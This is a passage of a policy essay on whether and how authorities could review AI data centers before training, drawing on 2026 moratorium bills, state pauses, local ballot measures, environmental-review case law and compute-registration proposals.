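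*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accepts that moratoriums could slow AI by denying it energy, but calls the one in this bill "a terrible idea" that would probably concentrate wealth further. Advice to investors in the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives that fear some support. It says that existing data centers face less competition and may earn higher rents as local limits make new capacity harder to add. A national halt would have the same effect on a larger scale. For example, SpaceXAI could keep renting Colossus to Anthropic, while a new developer could not build a data center.

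Industry groups mostly object that companies would build elsewhere. *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* cites Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who said that the aim should be to enable responsible development instead of delaying it, and that Americans should want the data centers and the jobs at home.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez partly answered these criticisms from the start. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez blamed the lack of federal legislation for AI surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. The pause is meant to obtain oversight, and companies get their building permits back once Congress provides it. The sponsors also present the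 export ban as a way to stop a global race. The condition on sharing wealth responds to Jacobin's concern.

The strength of this answer depends on Congress. If lawmakers could not agree on the conditions, construction would stay halted and models would still have no oversight. Owners of existing data centers would face less competition and so have a reason to prolong the halt. The sponsors can fairly reply that Congress has not produced that oversight without a moratorium either. But the bill makes agreement harder than it needs to be by tying the approval of AI products to union jobs, climate policy and the distribution of wealth. A majority that agreed only on product safety could not satisfy the bill's conditions.

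### State moratoriums and pauses

Three states came close to a general pause in 2026, and two of them imposed one. All of these measures rest on local harms.

| Measure | Trigger | Information sought | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | More than 20 MW | A state council's study of effects on customers, the grid and the environment | Lawmakers, who set a ban until November 2027 | Vetoed on 24 April |
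| New York, Responsible Data Center Development Act | 20 MW or more | An environmental impact report | Lawmakers, who set a one-year ban on state permits | Passed on 4 June, awaiting the governor's signature or veto |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 MW or more | A study of energy, water, air, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities | State environmental officials, who hold applications until the study is finished | In force since 14 July |
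| Texas, governor's directives | Data centers seeking grid connections or state permits | Effects on the grid, household bills and water | The governor, through state agencies | Permit reviews resumed on 16 November |

Maine's bill did not become law. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Governor Janet Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The project would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical connection, which she said would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Such an exemption makes sense in a rule about water and electricity bills, but not in one about model risk, because a building's previous use does not affect what the chips inside it can train.

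Mills said she would issue an executive order creating a council to study data centers, and she signed a separate law that excludes them from state business tax incentives. In NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said the veto put Maine in the position of states that try to regulate data centers after companies have built them and the damage has occurred. Her objection applies Collingridge's complaint about late control to water and electricity. The Jay project's developer said that part of the opponents' fear was "fear of AI".

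New York's legislature passed its data center moratorium bill by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Six weeks later, Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order, which made New York the first state with a moratorium. BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) reports that the legislature's bill also contains permanent rules, such as special electricity and water rates for data centers and a requirement that they use 90 percent renewable energy by 2040. As of 23 November, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

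Hochul's order does not cover local permits, routine state registrations or applications that officials had already judged complete, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Polk says the moratorium lasts until the Department of Public Service submits its final environmental study, although news reports describe it as lasting one year. The firm suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts or to qualify for an exemption.

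The exemptions again reflect concern about the building and its neighbours. Facilities used mainly for research are exempt, including those of Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York universities computing power for AI. Someone worried about model risk would examine a research cluster closely, because developers create new abilities there. King (2026) reports in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* that Hochul's stated aims were to protect people from higher utility bills, depleted water supplies and noise.

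The libertarian magazine Reason doubts even those grounds. Its article *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) calls fears about water and energy use disproven and objects to community funds that developers would have to finance. The article's figures also suggest that the measure would have little effect on AI, since as of February New York had 148 data centers and only six more in planning. None of the giant sites described earlier is in the state either. Davis Polk reports almost 12 GW of connection requests there, but such requests often come from backers without firm plans.

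### What Texas learned from its pause

Texas matters more to frontier AI because the Abilene data center is there. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that wanted to connect to the state's main grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Requests to connect had reached 474 GW. The grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its first combined review of large requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT had finished.

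Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that Abbott wanted agencies to find out how data centers affected grid reliability and security, household electricity bills and local water. He also wanted the companies to pay for all the electrical infrastructure they needed, but he did not ask what AI models they would train. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the pause could delay about 300 large data centers and noted that many other projects were not covered.

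Even so, the audit helps show whether early review is practical. By 5 November, three months after Abbott's order, 93 percent of the companies had answered ERCOT's questions, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. A grid operator can evidently get answers about hundreds of projects quickly when a connection depends on them, and the same method could be used for questions unrelated to electricity. The quality of the answers is harder to judge because ERCOT had not published its findings.

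Texas already tested whether projects were serious under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that requires applicants to prove they control a site, to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the state's utility regulator expects much of the 474 GW never to arrive; the grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. An authority concerned with models could use the same three requirements to screen out speculative projects before spending time on a review.

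The permit halt lasted eight weeks. The environmental regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and Kern notes that ERCOT's reports were not due until 10 December. The first permit after the pause, which covered air pollution, appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site. SpaceX develops the Grok models, so this was a frontier developer seeking permission to build.

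Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers can write stricter rules.

Other states have moved more slowly. Illinois lawmakers failed again in early December to agree on the POWER Act, a 638-page bill that would make data centers report their water and energy use. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) quotes the bill's House sponsor as saying that "everything" remained unresolved. In Vermont, Governor Phil Scott vetoed state rules on data centers, and one of his deputies later urged Congress to pass them (Robinson, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*, 2026).

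### The November ballot measures

Trackers disagree about what qualifies as a data-center measure, so their counts of those on local ballots on 3 November 2026 range from 41 to 47. They agree that voters favoured limits almost everywhere and that the industry's only clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count by the reference site Ballotpedia in which 46 of the 47 measures decided that year favoured limits.

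Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on local data-center moratoriums in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, with 77 percent for restrictions. Opponents in these places had organised well enough to get a question on the ballot, so the results may not represent the country. But in a March Gallup poll cited by Reason, 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities.

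Many measures were narrower than a full ban. The National Law Review found that the most common kind limited electrical demand, typically to 25 megawatts, and that others lasted for a fixed period such as 180 days. Ohio voted on 21 of the measures. In Sunbury, a city of fewer than 9,000 people where Amazon had planned a $2 billion site, more than 78 percent of voters supported a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. In Granville, 82 percent voted to ban all data centers. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

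According to The National Law Review, voters were concerned about power demand, building size, lost farmland, tax incentives and the public's say in decisions. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds pollution and the complaint that companies build disproportionately in communities of color. Some people were probably also voting against AI itself. Mother Jones cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, but the question combined the two.

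Limits based on these concerns restrict AI models only incidentally. Sunbury's ban would allow a 25-megawatt site, which could hold about 10,000 GB200 GPUs. At the efficiency assumed for Abilene, those GPUs would supply about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is less than a fifth of what Grok 4 used, but almost nine times the threshold at which developers must notify the EU of a model. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, partly because their gigawatt sites face delays.

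Harwood's measure came closest to early review. It would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects, but 325 of 430 voters rejected it. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026) reports that residents had learned of a 280-megawatt AI campus about three weeks before the city council approved it in September 2025. Construction began the same month. The local chamber of commerce later warned that the measure would cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a councilman feared that the developer might leave the city and take the tax revenue with it. One small town's vote is weak evidence about review in general. But it fits Collingridge's account of how control becomes difficult, because the campus was already under construction when people voted and the town was counting on its taxes.

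Local bans have delayed little construction so far. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, while developers expected 38 GW to come online by 2027. That comparison misses projects that companies quietly moved or never proposed. The National Law Review notes that state law often protects approved projects, so new bans will mostly affect sites that would have opened several years from now.

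The elections may have mattered more for who won office. Slade and colleagues, of the progressive outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium and six winning candidates for governor who supported a pause. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, campaigned for a statewide moratorium.

### The federal permitting law

The outgoing Congress instead promoted data-center growth, passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in early December. Trump signed it on 3 December. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) describes the act as a major boost to the AI boom. *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026) reports that it sets new deadlines for federal decisions on energy and infrastructure projects.

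The law changes how officials review projects under three environmental statutes. It gives opponents less time to challenge a project, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. AP notes that some communities could have fewer ways to stop projects they oppose. An authority that wanted to use federal environmental permits to examine model risk would now have less time.

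The same law requires new data centers either to plan how they will pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power supply. Abbott wanted the same in Texas, and Mills was willing to exempt a project that she thought would spare ratepayers higher bills. If these policies work, they will remove one of the main reasons states have given for pausing construction. A governor who had paused data centers over electricity bills would then have little reason to continue the pause, even if AI models had become more dangerous.

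## Has any facility been reviewed before its effects could be known?

In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington ordered the US government to study the effects of breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, before anyone had commercialised them. Much of the court's reasoning about when to require a study also applies to AI data centers. But the court required only a report, and later rulings make it unlikely that an environmental permit could depend on what a data center will train.

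### The breeder-reactor case

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they take a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the likely effects and the alternatives. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was developing the breeder reactor, agreed to write a statement for each test plant but not for the whole program.

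In a breeder reactor, neutrons from the core turn some of the uranium-238 in a surrounding blanket into plutonium-239, which, unlike uranium-238, can sustain a chain reaction. The Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion on the program, and Nixon had promised a successful demonstration by 1980.

The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued to get a statement on the whole breeder program. The Commission replied that the effects were too remote and that it would have to "look into the crystal ball". The trial judge agreed with the Commission. Hart (1972) found it uncertain whether breeders would ever be economically feasible.

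The appeals court reversed his decision. Its opinion, by Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, describes the Collingridge dilemma seven years before Collingridge published his book. An agency that writes its statement too early can only guess, and Wright did not want impact statements modelled on Jules Verne. An agency that waits until the technology has proved itself will write an accurate statement after the money has gone and the alternatives have been lost. To find the right moment, he proposed weighing four questions:

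- How likely is the technology to become commercially viable, and how soon?
- How much meaningful information is already available about its effects and about the alternatives?
- How far is the program committing resources irretrievably and closing off other options?
- How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

Wright thought that all four answers favoured writing the statement immediately. The Commission had a detailed schedule up to 1980. It had already estimated how much radioactive waste one commercial plant would produce each year and how many plants utilities would build by 2000, so it could multiply the two. It was spending over $100 million a year and admitted that this had slowed work on other new technologies. It expected breeders to produce 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, and that waste would remain dangerous for hundreds of years.

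He rejected the objection that the program's environmental effects were too speculative to forecast. The Commission had used a cost-benefit analysis that ran past the year 2000 to persuade Congress to fund the program. He reasoned that if its economic forecasts were good enough for that, similar environmental forecasts would be good enough for planning how to limit the harm.

The Commission could write the statement in general terms, say what it could not yet predict and amend the statement as it learned more. An agency that thought a statement premature should give its reasons and reconsider regularly, perhaps every year. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) calls this a "tiered" approach, with a broad statement early in a program and more specific ones for each later project. The court did not halt the program, and the plaintiffs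 had not asked it to.

Wright's confidence in the breeder was misplaced. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983, and the United States never built a commercial breeder industry. Hart was closer to the truth about the economics. Wright had relied largely on the optimism of the agency promoting the reactor, and a reviewer who judges a data center by its developer's announcements could make the same mistake. Wright's mistake did little damage in 1973 because the court had only required a report. An authority that delayed or refused a project because of a bad forecast would do much more damage.

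The four questions soon lost most of their legal force. In 1975 the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, applied them to coal mining across parts of four western states, where federal agencies had not proposed a regional plan. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). The Court held that NEPA requires an impact statement when an agency makes a proposal and contains no provision for balancing factors before then. The majority worried that agencies would write many unnecessary statements about projects that never went ahead. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in part, replied that early consideration was the purpose of the law and that the test would apply to only a few clear cases.

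*Kleppe* did not overturn the breeder ruling and cited it on another point. But courts can no longer use the four questions to require an environmental impact statement before there is a proposal. An agency or legislature could still use them to decide when a review is worth doing.

### The same questions about a gigawatt data center

No court appears to have put Wright's questions to an AI data center, so the right-hand column of this table is analysis, not law.

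| Question | Breeder program in 1973 | Gigawatt data center |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and timing | Demonstration promised by 1980 | Doubtful when announced; likely once construction starts, with a gigawatt of power 1 to 3.6 years later |
| Information | Estimates of waste per plant and number of plants | Good estimates of power and compute; a 284-fold range for a model's effective compute |
| Commitment | Over $100 million a year, at the expense of rival technologies | About $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, two-thirds of it for servers and networking |
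| Severity | Waste that stays dangerous for centuries | Disputed, but possibly catastrophic |

A breeder reactor could do little except generate power and make plutonium, so its main effects were about as likely as its construction. A data center has more uses, so an owner who starts building one will very probably finish it but may not use it to train a frontier model, as the change of use at Colossus 1 showed.

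The greatest difference is in the information available to reviewers. The Commission could estimate total waste by multiplying the waste from one plant by the number of plants. A reviewer can estimate a data center's electricity, water and compute in a similar way, but no figure exists for danger per FLOP.

Wright's point about the cost-benefit analysis still partly applies here, because a developer that has told investors what its future models will earn can't easily claim to have no idea what they will do. An authority could reasonably ask to see a company's internal forecasts without placing much trust in them. A revenue forecast can predict demand correctly without identifying dangerous abilities, and Anthropic badly misjudged even its own growth.

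The law of nuclear plants partly supports reviewing a data center earlier than a week before training. Wright cites a 1971 case, *Calvert Cliffs*, in which his court refused to let the Commission put off environmental questions until a finished plant applied for its operating license. The court said that considering them then would be "a hollow exercise", because construction would have restricted the choices. A reactor without an operating license is nearly worthless. If a data center's owner is refused permission for a particular training run, the owner can still use the data center to serve customers or sell its chips, so a late refusal would cost the owner less. The argument that early review is the last useful chance is therefore weaker for data centers than it was for reactors.

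Based on these questions, the best time for a review seems to be between groundbreaking and the delivery of the chips. By then most speculative projects have dropped out, and most of the money is still unspent. Information about the model would still be poor, but Wright responded to poor information by requiring the agency to write down what it did not know. That supports requiring a report at the infrastructure stage, but it doesn't show that an authority should be able to refuse a project based on that report.

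Wright agreed with the Commission's former chairman that it would be a mistake to use a report on one facility to answer broad questions about a whole program. A gigawatt data center is one facility, but much of the worry about AI concerns the program behind it, in which several companies are trying to keep training larger models. The breeder program belonged to a federal agency that asked Congress for money every year, whereas AI developers mostly spend private money, so there is no federal program for a broad statement to cover. Following Wright's approach would mean a national assessment of larger AI models first and short reports on individual sites afterwards.

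### Effects separate in time and place

NEPA applies to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. For these projects, an agency must decide how far from the building to look for effects. The Supreme Court's current answer comes from *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Kavanaugh, 2025), a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah.

The railway would carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network and on to refineries in states such as Louisiana and Texas. The federal Surface Transportation Board wrote more than 3,600 pages on the railway's effects. The Board noted that the railway might lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. The D.C. Circuit thought those effects were reasonably foreseeable and struck down the Board's approval.

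All eight participating justices voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion, which four others joined, and three concurred only in the result. Kavanaugh held that courts must largely defer to an agency's judgment about how much to study. He also held that an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even if its own project might foreseeably lead to that one, especially when it has no authority over the separate project, as the Board had none over drilling or refining. An effect of the project itself can still count if it appears later or far away. The law firm Perkins Coie comments in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* that the ruling breaks little new ground.

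Whether a data center's review should include a future AI model is open to argument, because the case was about oil. One argument for including it is that training isn't a separate project, since it happens inside the building and is what the owner built it for. The electricity and water used in training certainly count as effects of the data center.

The harm from a model is further removed. Before it occurs, a developer has to choose the data and methods and train the model, the model has to be released or stolen, and often someone else has to misuse it. A federal agency that approves filling a wetland has no authority over any of those steps. It could probably leave them out of its environmental impact statement, and a court would probably defer to that choice.

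An older Supreme Court case, *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), supports the same conclusion. People living near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant argued that restarting one of its reactors would damage their mental health. The Court held that NEPA covers only effects with a close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. A cyberattack using a model trained in Texas would not result from any change to the air, land or water around the data center.

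An agency might still decide to write about model risk, and the same deference could protect that decision, but the agency would gain little. Kavanaugh describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", so the agency would have to approve or refuse the project under whatever other law gives it authority. A law about wetlands contains no standard for judging an AI model. Better forecasts would not change this, because the Court excluded the drilling and refining even assuming they were foreseeable.

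### Effects that are inevitable and can be estimated

British judges reached nearly the opposite result in another oil case. A developer wanted to produce oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey for 20 years. British law, which follows an EU directive here, required an environmental impact assessment covering the project's likely significant effects, both direct and indirect. The developer counted only the greenhouse gases released within the site's boundary, about 141,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and called the effect on the climate negligible. It left out what would happen when customers burned the oil:

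3.3 million tonnes of oil × 3.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne = 10.6 million tonnes

In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled three to two that the council had acted unlawfully by approving oil wells without considering the emissions from burning the oil, which would be 75 times those from the well site itself. Both sides accepted that someone would inevitably burn the oil and that the emissions were easy to estimate. It made no difference that the oil would be refined first or might be burned abroad.

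The absence of any geographical limit would help someone who wanted to include the worldwide effects of an AI model, but other parts of the judgment would not. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, said that "conjecture and speculation have no place" in an assessment. Officials do not have to assess an effect if they lack the evidence to judge whether it is likely. He added that lacking that evidence is different from finding the effect unlikely.

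The UK Supreme Court majority also explained where the chain of effects might end. A lower-court judge had worried that a steelworks would have to account for emissions from every car and aircraft made with its steel. The majority replied that steel has many possible uses, so officials could reasonably decide that they could not meaningfully estimate those emissions.

By that reasoning, which again goes beyond the case itself, a data center's compute is more like steel than oil. The chips will inevitably consume electricity, and engineers can estimate the emissions from generating it. The chips will also almost certainly run AI models of some kind, but whether they produce a dangerous one depends on the choices of people who may not yet have rented them. No published factor converts FLOP into harm the way 3.22 converts oil into carbon dioxide.

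Courts have not settled whether a review must cover an effect that is probable but not inevitable. Essex Court Chambers' *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (2025) notes that the first case after *Finch*, about a coal mine at Whitehaven, did not raise this question because the burning of the coal was also inevitable. Mondaq's *Administrative Court Reaffirms Environmental Assessment Duties Post Finch* reads the law as requiring assessment only if the effect is likely and officials can assess it meaningfully.

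A model's effects could fail to meet the likelihood requirement even if forecasting improved. The UK Supreme Court mentioned guidance that equates "likely" with a probability of at least 66 percent, suggested that this might be too strict, and left the question open. Even if the standard were only "more probable than not", a well-founded estimate that a site had a 2 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe would not meet it, and many people who worry about AI have probabilities of that size in mind.

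In Britain, better evidence about what a given site will produce could therefore bring some of a model's effects into an assessment, particularly common harms that are more likely than not to occur. But in the United States, an agency would need authority over the models themselves.

Lord Sales, who dissented, objected that local councils often take these decisions, whereas national governments set policy on emissions from burning fuel. He thought it constitutionally inappropriate for a council to take control of that policy through its own view of one project. The objection is at least as strong for AI, where a council with no expertise in the technology would be judging risks to people all over the world.

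### What a zoning board can consider

Most American data centers need approval from this kind of local body. States give local governments their zoning powers, and many states modelled their laws on the Commerce Department's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* of the 1920s. The act lets local governments regulate the height and size of buildings, how much of a plot they cover, population density, and whether the land is used for trade, industry, housing or other purposes. Rules for data centers typically also limit noise, backup generators, and water or power use, and set a minimum distance from houses. A board may also require something, such as a sound barrier, as a condition of approval.

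These powers let a board treat a data center differently from a warehouse, because the two affect their neighbours differently, but give it almost no basis for distinguishing between two data centers that run different models. Training and inference can use the same chips, cooling and substation, so neighbours would notice little difference. A board that refused a site because its owner might train a model capable of helping a terrorist would probably face a lawsuit on the grounds that its reason had nothing to do with land use.

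British planning policy tells planners to ask whether a development is an acceptable use of land and to leave the control of processes and emissions to pollution regulators, on the assumption that those regulators will do their job. The Horse Hill developer cited this policy, but the UK Supreme Court did not accept it as a reason to avoid assessing the emissions. The assumption also makes sense only where such a regulator exists, and no American regulator has general authority over the training of AI models.

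A local government can block a very large site for ordinary reasons, as Sunbury did with its 25-megawatt limit, but it cannot easily use zoning to find out what the owner plans to train or to make approval depend on those plans.

### A laboratory redesigned before construction

An assessment that cannot stop a project may still improve it. Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court requires assessment of downstream environmental effects* quotes a passage from *Finch* on how the process sometimes reveals design changes that would reduce a project's harm. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is an example from outside planning law.

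The US Department of Homeland Security planned the facility to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. Scientists at the new site would study dangerous animal diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle and pigs. The site was in the middle of cattle country. Before releasing money for construction, Congress required the department to assess the risk of a pathogen escaping and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to check that assessment.

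The Council's 2010 *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* found that the department's figures implied a nearly 70 percent chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside the laboratory during its 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The Council thought the real risk could be higher.

Congress asked for another assessment. By the time the department finished it in 2012, the design was about 65 percent complete, and the designers had strengthened the building against tornadoes and added backup protection to systems such as air filtration. The new estimate of the risk was 0.11 percent over 50 years. Assuming the risk is the same every year, the estimate fell from about 1 in 42 a year to about 1 in 45,000.

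The Council did not believe the new number. In its 2012 review, it called the second assessment a substantial improvement on the first, but said that the department had used optimistic and unsupported rates of human error, underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and not properly allowed for safeguards failing together. Nobody can therefore say how much of the 600-fold reduction came from a safer building rather than more optimistic assumptions.

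Even so, the way the review worked is relevant to early review of data centers. It took place while the design could still be changed on paper, Congress controlled the money, and people outside the department checked its figures. Construction of the main laboratory began in 2015.

### A collider reviewed when nearly complete

The best-known safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, came when the machine was almost finished. The collider smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Construction began in 1991, and in 1999 letters in *Scientific American* and a newspaper story raised the possibility that its collisions could destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to look into it.

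Physicists reviewed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) for catastrophic risks before it began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek considered whether the collisions might create a black hole, or tip empty space into a more stable state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. They also considered whether the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They concluded that the collider was safe, mainly because cosmic rays, some with energies comparable to the collider's, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

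By 1999, after eight years of work, there was little left to redesign. If the physicists had found a serious danger, the laboratory could have run the machine at lower energy or abandoned it. Waiting had also given them little new information. In 1983, before construction began, the astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used cosmic rays to argue that colliders would not destabilise empty space. The physicists could have done the review at the start, when finding a serious danger would have cost the laboratory far less.

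Reviewers of a data center would learn much more about the planned training run by waiting, so they face a trade-off that the collider's reviewers did not.

### Reviewers who could name the hazard

In all of these reviews, people knew which hazards to look for. The breeder would produce plutonium and radioactive waste. The Kansas laboratory might release a virus that veterinarians had studied for a century. Even the collider's critics, who feared events no one had ever seen, could describe three specific ones and say what kind of collision would cause them.

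Because the reviewers knew the hazard, they could trace how the building might cause harm. Foot-and-mouth virus has to leave the laboratory through the air, in waste, on a person or through a hole in the wall, and engineers can build barriers to stop it. The collider's physicists knew the energy of each collision and could look for similar collisions in nature.

Reviewers of an AI data center can name broad kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. They can't say which of these a model trained there will make possible, and inspecting the building wouldn't help them find out. Reviewers of particle colliders could point to cosmic rays, which had already caused similar collisions in nature without disaster. AI models have no natural equivalent. The closest substitute is testing earlier models, which offers much less reassurance.

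In the Kansas case, experts who knew the virus, the building and the wind could not agree on whether the risk was anywhere near 0.11 percent. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe from a data center would deserve even less confidence, because nobody has designed its future model yet.

Theft of a model's weights is an exception, because reviewers can identify the risk before the model exists and the building's design affects it. Thieves have to get in through a door, a network connection or an employee, much as a virus has to get out of a lab through a vent, and stronger barriers are easier to include in a design than to add later. These barriers would protect the model from theft but would not limit what its owner trains or releases.

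## What could a review ask for and require?

An authority can require a data center to protect model weights from theft without knowing anything about the model. It can also ask who owns the chips, how fast they are and how the network connects them. To impose stricter measures, such as a cap on compute, it needs at least a rough idea of how much compute is dangerous. The table lists the main options, from least to most restrictive.

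| Form of review | What the authority must know | Who could run it | Forecast of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owner, tenants, chips and network | A commerce department or grid operator | None |
| Design conditions | Plans for the building, network and chips | A permitting office with security specialists | None |
| Faster permits in return for conditions | Whether the project meets a published checklist | A planning agency | None, but some conditions depend on the site's use |
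| Licences for clusters and training | Compute, ownership and safety plans | A national AI regulator | A general judgement about compute, or a specific forecast if the licence depends on abilities |
| Caps on total capacity | Every large cluster and all chip production | Several governments together | A general judgement about compute and future methods |

### Registration

A register of large clusters would list each site's owner and tenants, peak FLOP per second, memory, network layout and the share of the site intended for training. Peak speed sets the upper limit on compute. Memory and network determine how much of that speed a training run can use, because chips sit idle while they wait for data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using FLOP and FLOP per second as the main triggers for official attention. It would leave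 memory speed and network bandwidth to follow-up checks, since both are too complex and variable for a clear rule.

Researchers' proposed thresholds for registering a cluster differ by a factor of thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a threshold of one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts a cluster as large if it has thousands of high-end chips, but says a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be more practical. The threshold in the revoked US reporting order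 was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

Early review could not use the lowest of these thresholds, because a company can buy 17 chips without building anything. A threshold near 100,000 would cover only sites that outsiders can notice in advance, and few companies would have to fill in the form. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers registering data centers that have no AI chips but could house them later. Such a rule would have covered Meta's Prometheus during its years as a conventional data center.

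The share of computing intended for training would be the least reliable entry. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its data center for inference while devoting the whole site to one training run. On the earlier assumptions for Abilene, the claim would imply 7 × 10^26 FLOP of training, when the actual run would use 3.5 × 10^27, five times as much. An honest owner's entry could be just as wrong, because plans can change, as they did at Colossus 1.

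Regular reports after the site opens would correct some of these errors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how much compute each customer has used and check the total against the accelerator-hours they billed. The companies would report twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to an approved auditor. The proposal concerns exported chips, but the same calculation would work at any site. A 100-day training run could begin and end between two reports, so an authority that wanted to intervene would need advance notice of large runs.

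*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a related idea, know-your-customer rules modelled on those for banks. A cloud company would report each customer's identity, employees and intended use of the chips. With these reports and a register of owners, an authority would know whom to question when a site's owner or purpose changed.

The evidence that registration would work is limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the revoked US order as evidence that governments can administer compute reporting, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate such reports are when companies try to mislead. Even the claim about administration overstates what the order showed, since the Commerce Department never finished its rule for regular reports. The Texas audit is better evidence because a grid connection depended on the answers.

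### Conditions on the design

A register gives an authority information but no means of acting on it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the technical and legal means to halt AI development (an "Off Switch") before they agree on whether to use it. They favour an eventual halt, but they think people who don't fear losing control of AI would also have reasons to want the option, such as preventing terrorism. For a data center, building an Off Switch would mean attaching conditions at the design stage, which is when designers strengthened the Kansas laboratory.

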